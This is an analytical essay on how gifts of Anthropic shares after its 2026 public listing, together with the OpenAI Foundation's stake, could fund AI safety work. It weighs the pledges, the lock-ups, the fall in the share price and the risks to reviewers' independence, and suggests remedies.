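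A letter of 22 September from two Republican committee chairmen in the House, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, came closest to the complaints about donors. They asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to investigate whether tax-exempt groups opposing American data centres had served foreign interests, and whether donor-advised funds had hidden the source of the money. *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, shows that their targets were groups linked to Neville Roy Singham, a businessman living in Shanghai, and not the funders of AI safety. But AI safety donors also use donor-advised funds, so tighter rules from Congress on anonymous giving would affect them.

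## Donations from the shares of AI companies, 2021 to 2026

Jaan Tallinn led the first large investment in Anthropic, in 2021. The round raised $124 million at a valuation of $623 million, according to the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev (*Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini*, 2025). Dustin Moskovitz also invested early. Both men were already among the largest donors to work on AI risk, so some of the field's money now depended on how well an AI company did.

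Tallinn had earlier invested in DeepMind, partly because he hoped to influence how it treated safety. He later had mixed feelings about Anthropic, because he thought it was good to have a company that focused on safety, but it was also one more company building powerful AI. Moskovitz promised to put any profit back into his philanthropy, but that doesn't explain why he chose to invest in Anthropic.

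An investor who fears AI can argue that careful shareholders will put less pressure on a company to make quick profits, and that the company's success could pay for safety research. The strength of this argument depends on who else would have invested. If Anthropic could easily have raised the $124 million from ordinary investors, Tallinn and Moskovitz did little to speed it up, but they probably didn't gain much influence either. If it couldn't, they had real influence but also share responsibility for adding a competitor to the AI race.

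When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its valuation was about 2,400 times what it had been in 2021. Early shareholders gained less, because each new round of investment reduces the percentage that existing shareholders own. Even if later rounds had cut an early stake to a quarter of its original percentage, $1 million invested in 2021 would have become about $600 million. Äripäev reports that the size of Tallinn's stake after the 2021 round is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of his giving depends on it.

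Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Their spokesperson told The New York Times about the transfer, according to the Associated Press, but the nonprofit's name is not public. Although the couple won't profit, their AI grants will still depend on Anthropic's success if the nonprofit keeps the shares and uses them to fund AI safety work, but not if it sells the shares or spends the proceeds on something like malaria nets.

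### What Anthropic, its founders and its staff promised

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that it offered 980 million shares in its initial public offering (IPO), nearly all of them newly issued. The sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had promised but not yet issued. The banks that ran the sale then bought more shares, which brought the total raised to $93.5 billion. Almost all of this went to Anthropic to spend on its business, and none of it was a donation.

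The largest charitable pledge comes from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. That is about three times what Transformer had estimated earlier in the year. The small print describes the pledges as *'Voluntary, revocable'*, which Canelakes (2026) used as her headline. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the pledges were not legally binding and the founders had not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

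The founders may well keep their promise, since they made it in public and breaking it would be embarrassing. But other rich people have been slow to act on similar promises. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Anthropic itself promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Sultan and Shah reported in October that the plan needed stockholders' approval (*Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*). The fund may give to nonprofits, pay groups of people directly or help workers affected by AI, but it may not use its shares for lobbying or political gifts. Its first announced commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers.

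The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike an American private foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, said in The New Indian Express's *From Carnegie to Claude* that this leaves decisions with Anthropic and makes transparency voluntary. Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities.

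Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares to charities of their choice. The company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees, and one for each share given by newer staff. If a longer-serving employee gives 10,000 shares, worth $830,000 at the offer price, Anthropic adds 30,000, and the charity receives 40,000 shares worth $3.32 million. Employees' gifts almost certainly bring in more money, because Anthropic issues the extra shares only when an employee gives. It was unclear whether small gifts had this effect in Peter Thiel's matching drives for the Singularity Institute.

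TechCrunch, a technology news site, estimated that all this could bring charities $156 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* breaks the estimate down into $80 billion for the fund, $23 billion from staff and $53 billion in matching, with the fund valued at about $95 a share. The founders' $112 billion is not part of it. If TechCrunch used the same share price throughout, the four promises compare like this:

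| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 (offer price) | Value at $111.50 (first trade) | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1,349 million | $112 billion | $150 billion | The founders |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $94 billion | Anthropic |
| Company matching | 558 million | $46 billion | $62 billion | Staff who give |
| Staff pledges | 242 million | $20 billion | $27 billion | Staff who give |
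| Total (rounded) | 2,996 million | $249 billion | $334 billion | |

The total is about 18% of Anthropic's shares, close to the "roughly 20%" that Sultan and Shah report for all its public-benefit commitments, so the table is unlikely to count many shares twice. News reports have mixed up the promises, however. Faisal includes the founders' pledges in a $144 billion pool, but TechCrunch's three items alone were worth roughly that much at the share price he used. The founders' pledges would have added another $118 billion.

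### How much could reach AI-risk organisations

The Public Benefit Fund seems unlikely to fund AI-risk organisations. It can give to nonprofits, so they are eligible, but its first commitment was for workers. Olson (2026) also reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic plans to keep much of its public-benefit work, including safety research, inside the company.

Staff gifts and the matching shares are a more promising source of money for work on AI risk. They come to about $66 billion at the offer price, and many of the people who choose the recipients worry about AI. According to UA.News, TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of the money would go to groups associated with effective altruism and AI safety research. If a tenth of the $66 billion went to work on AI risk over ten years, it would provide $660 million a year,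 about two thirds of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

The figure of a tenth is only an illustration, because effective altruists support many causes. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes animal charities preparing for the same money. The director of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that he had already met a couple of Anthropic employees. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is also preparing to grow. According to the Treasury secretary, one co-founder planned to give to a children's savings programme named after President Trump.

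Effective altruists may also be a smaller share of Anthropic's staff than people assume. Transformer guessed that dozens or even hundreds of employees had pledged a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can. The Financial Times later counted more than 60 current and former employees who had done so, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. That is roughly 1% of Anthropic's workforce of about 5,300. But the early employees own more shares, get a better donation match and include some of the company's best-known effective altruists, so the movement's share of the money could be much larger.

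Some charities and donors acted before any of this money arrived. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new diseases, argued in December 2025 that his own donations would do more good now than later if a lot of money was about to reach the charities he cared about. Coefficient Giving expanded in 2026 partly for the same reason.

### Lock-ups and the fall in the share price

Most of the promised shares could not be turned into cash immediately. In a lock-up, shareholders agree not to sell for a set period after a flotation, so that they don't flood the market. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that, most of them must commit in advance to the number of shares, the price and the date. An employee with 10,000 shares could therefore sell 1,000 in November. Many employees could not sell or give away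 most of their shares until spring 2027.

The releases could push down the price. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out a schedule under which up to 1.6 billion shares could become available for sale in the first 76 days, more than the whole offering. Up to 1.7 billion more could follow just after the annual results, and up to 3 billion a few months later. Many owners will keep their shares, but buyers may still pay less if they expect many others to sell.

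The price fell long before most of these shares could be sold. The shares first traded at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* that they fell as low as $75.61 on 24 November, the fourth day of trading, before closing at $81.91. Between the first trade and that low, the four promises lost about $108 billion in paper value, roughly a hundred times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety in the whole year.

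No charity lost money it had already received, and a few days' trading is weak evidence of what the shares will be worth in 2028. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* points out that Facebook's shares also fell below their offer price on their second trading day. Those shares later paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. But a charity that had based its hiring plans on the first day's price would have needed a new budget by the following Tuesday.

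The Public Benefit Fund is even more sensitive to the share price than the other promises. Anthropic's board may give it another 2% of the company each time the valuation rises by 50%, starting at about $124.50 a share. At that price the fund's original shares would be worth $105 billion and the extra 2% would add about $42 billion, so a 50% rise in the price could more than double the fund.

Even gifts that staff complete on time may reach charities slowly. Anthropic works with companies that offer donor-advised funds, such as Daffy. Shares in these accounts have already been donated, unlike those the founders have pledged, but they can stay there for years. Daffy's head, Adam Nash, expects AI workers to pass the money on faster than earlier donors did because they already see AI's effects.

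### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth also depends on one AI company. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake valued at about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025, and it can appoint OpenAI's board. Unlike Tallinn and Moskovitz, who made their fortunes elsewhere and then bought shares in Anthropic, the foundation has had its wealth in OpenAI from the start.

The OpenAI Foundation groups its work on AI risk under "AI resilience". Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the team, which concentrates on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. A forecast that the foundation would give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after nothing in 2025, was a guess based partly on its plan to give away $1 billion across all causes that year.

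Much of this work could be useful whoever pays for it. Better defences against engineered viruses or computer break-ins protect people from misuse of any company's models, and a grantee working on them rarely has to say whether OpenAI is behaving responsibly. But if the foundation funded tests of OpenAI's models, it would be paying for a judgement on the company that provides nearly all its wealth. The foundation also can't sell its stake on the stock market yet, because OpenAI isn't planning to list before 2027.

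### Whether reviewers can stay independent

The argument that this money creates a conflict of interest has four premises:

1. Donors own shares in an AI company, or owe their fortunes to it.
2. Some of the groups they support judge how safe that company is.
3. A harsh judgement could cost such a group money.
4. People who stand to lose money sometimes soften what they say, often without noticing.

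If all four are true, the money will probably make some judgements more lenient. The argument does not require a dishonest donor or a threat, and it does not show that any particular review is wrong.

Many of the donors own shares, but it is less certain that they will support groups that judge Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, thinks they might. He led the development of the company's updated Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of more powerful models. In February 2026, Anthropic used the new version to recommend that large AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it required that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer reports that Karnofsky then wrote on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are socially close to the AI safety community and could be "a major source of donations" for nonprofits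 that might do the reviewing.

Transformer gives METR and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute as examples of groups that could take on this work. A rule about financial interest would plainly exclude a reviewer that owned Anthropic shares, but it is less clear whether the rule would exclude one that sold donated shares immediately and hoped for more from the same donors the next year.

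A harsh review could cost the reviewer money if donors stop giving or if the share price falls. Suppose a group expects 20,000 shares next year, worth $1.66 million at the offer price. A 5% fall in the price would cost it $83,000, but a single report will rarely move the price of such a large company that much. Offending the donor is a far larger risk, because the group could lose the whole $1.66 million.

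The fourth premise has the least direct evidence. Wolfolds told The New Indian Express that nonprofits tend to reorient their programmes towards the money, which supports the premise in general but doesn't show that an evaluator has softened a finding about Anthropic. Such cases would be hard to find because outsiders see only the published report.

Donors can also influence what the public hears without changing anyone's mind, by funding groups they already agree with. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Critics see this as motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for what suits them. Staff who share his view could sincerely prefer technical research to groups that want to stop their employer. Transformer suggests that MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI, among others, will get little of the money. Tax law also favors research charities,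 because American donors can deduct gifts to them but not to groups that mainly lobby.

Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her suspicion has some basis, given Moskovitz and Tuna's early investment in Anthropic and Karnofsky's ties to both organisations. But the couple have given up any personal profit from the stake, and a rejection alone would not show the foundation's motive, because it has other possible reasons to refuse. Its staff may think public protest is ineffective or a pause is a bad idea, and Moskovitz had already dropped other causes because the criticism took up too much of his time.

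A better test is whether funders without a stake in Anthropic give to such groups more readily than funders with one. Tallinn doesn't fit Elmore's theory well. He led the 2021 investment, yet he supports speed limits and off-switches for AI, and the fund he finances offered to match $1.6 million of donations to MIRI. So a shareholder can fund severe criticism of the industry. But Tallinn held these views long before Anthropic existed, so his case is weak evidence about a 28-year-old employee whose friends and savings are all at the company.

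Defenders of the money can also reply that donors who think AI might kill everyone have a strong reason to want honest reviewers, because their shares would be worthless if it did. There are also many donors. Anthropic says about half its employees take part in donation matching, so a reviewer that offends one donor can ask another. But the donors all work for the same company and many know each other, so a report that angered one might well anger many others.

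### Possible remedies

A blind fund would pool gifts and have independent managers choose the recipients, without telling donors where their money went or grantees who gave it. Donors then couldn't punish a critic, and grantees wouldn't feel indebted to a particular donor. This works well if the money comes from many sources. If eight of a fund's ten donors work at Anthropic, everyone can guess where most of the money comes from, and the managers know that a fall in Anthropic's shares would shrink the next round of grants.

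Donors or charities can solve that problem by selling the shares and buying a broad range of investments, so that the grants no longer depend on one company. Lock-ups delay this, and founders with billions of dollars in shares can't sell quickly without lowering the price. Selling also doesn't remove an employee's loyalty to colleagues. One argument for keeping some AI shares is that they will probably be worth most if AI advances unusually fast, which is when safety work is most urgent. This argument is reasonable for donors who fund basic research, but poor for those who pay for reviews of the company whose shares they hold.

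Anthropic tries to keep money and judgement apart through its corporate structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the share sale, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees elect a majority of the board. The trustees have included Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, and Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neither job comes with Anthropic shares, but both organisations have belonged to the same network of donors and grantees, and Anthropic's staff could give to either. Rules about trustees' personal profit don't address the influence such donations might have.

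Reviewers could limit how much they take from people connected with any one AI company. A reviewer with $4 million from other sources and a limit of 20% of its budget could accept only $1 million from Anthropic's staff, for a total of $5 million, even if they offered $10 million. Losing that $1 million would hurt the reviewer but wouldn't force it to close. The limit would have to cover money that arrives through donor-advised funds and other grantmakers, so the reviewer would need to ask where its gifts came from and refuse any whose source it couldn't learn.

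Public funding would replace private donors entirely. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, already tests advanced models, and a state could also charge every large AI company a fee and let an independent agency choose the reviewers. But public programmes are much smaller than the sums in the table, and the British government's alignment fund takes money from AI companies. Governments also have their own interests, and after the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism, an American reviewer might fear the White House as much as a donor.

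A donor limit and prompt sale of donated shares seem the most practical steps for the few groups that judge AI companies, because the groups can adopt both without waiting for a company or a government. They would have to turn away some money. Most alignment researchers never have to judge whether a company is safe, so applying the same limits to them would lose the field a lot of funding and protect less.

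### How this differs from FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was also an early investor in Anthropic, so charities have some reason to be nervous. The most important difference from FTX is that Anthropic's staff earned their shares lawfully from a company with real products and revenue, while FTX gave away money when it owed its customers billions. Kaufman told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares. This is a good argument about staff gifts, but it doesn't cover money still in the Public Benefit Fund, which belongs to Anthropic. Creditors might pursue that money if the company failed, although its shares would be worth very little by then.

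Anthropic also has far more donors than FTX had. Nearly everything the Future Fund gave came from four people in one group of businesses, while thousands of employees may donate Anthropic shares. But the seven founders and the company-owned fund account for about 73% of the total promised value in the table. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, through a company they set up.

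All the promises still depend on one volatile asset, so the donors can all become poorer at once. A crash in AI shares would probably also shrink the OpenAI Foundation's wealth and Tallinn's. The head of Wild Animal Initiative told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. A charity with a hundred donors at Anthropic would still depend on one company's shares, and if their price halved, the value of every gift would halve too.

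A charity can protect itself from a fall in the share price by selling donated shares on the day it receives them, but it can't sell shares that donors have only promised. If the company's staff have promised it 30,000 shares for spring 2027, those shares would have been worth about $3.3 million at the first trade and $2.3 million at the low five days later.
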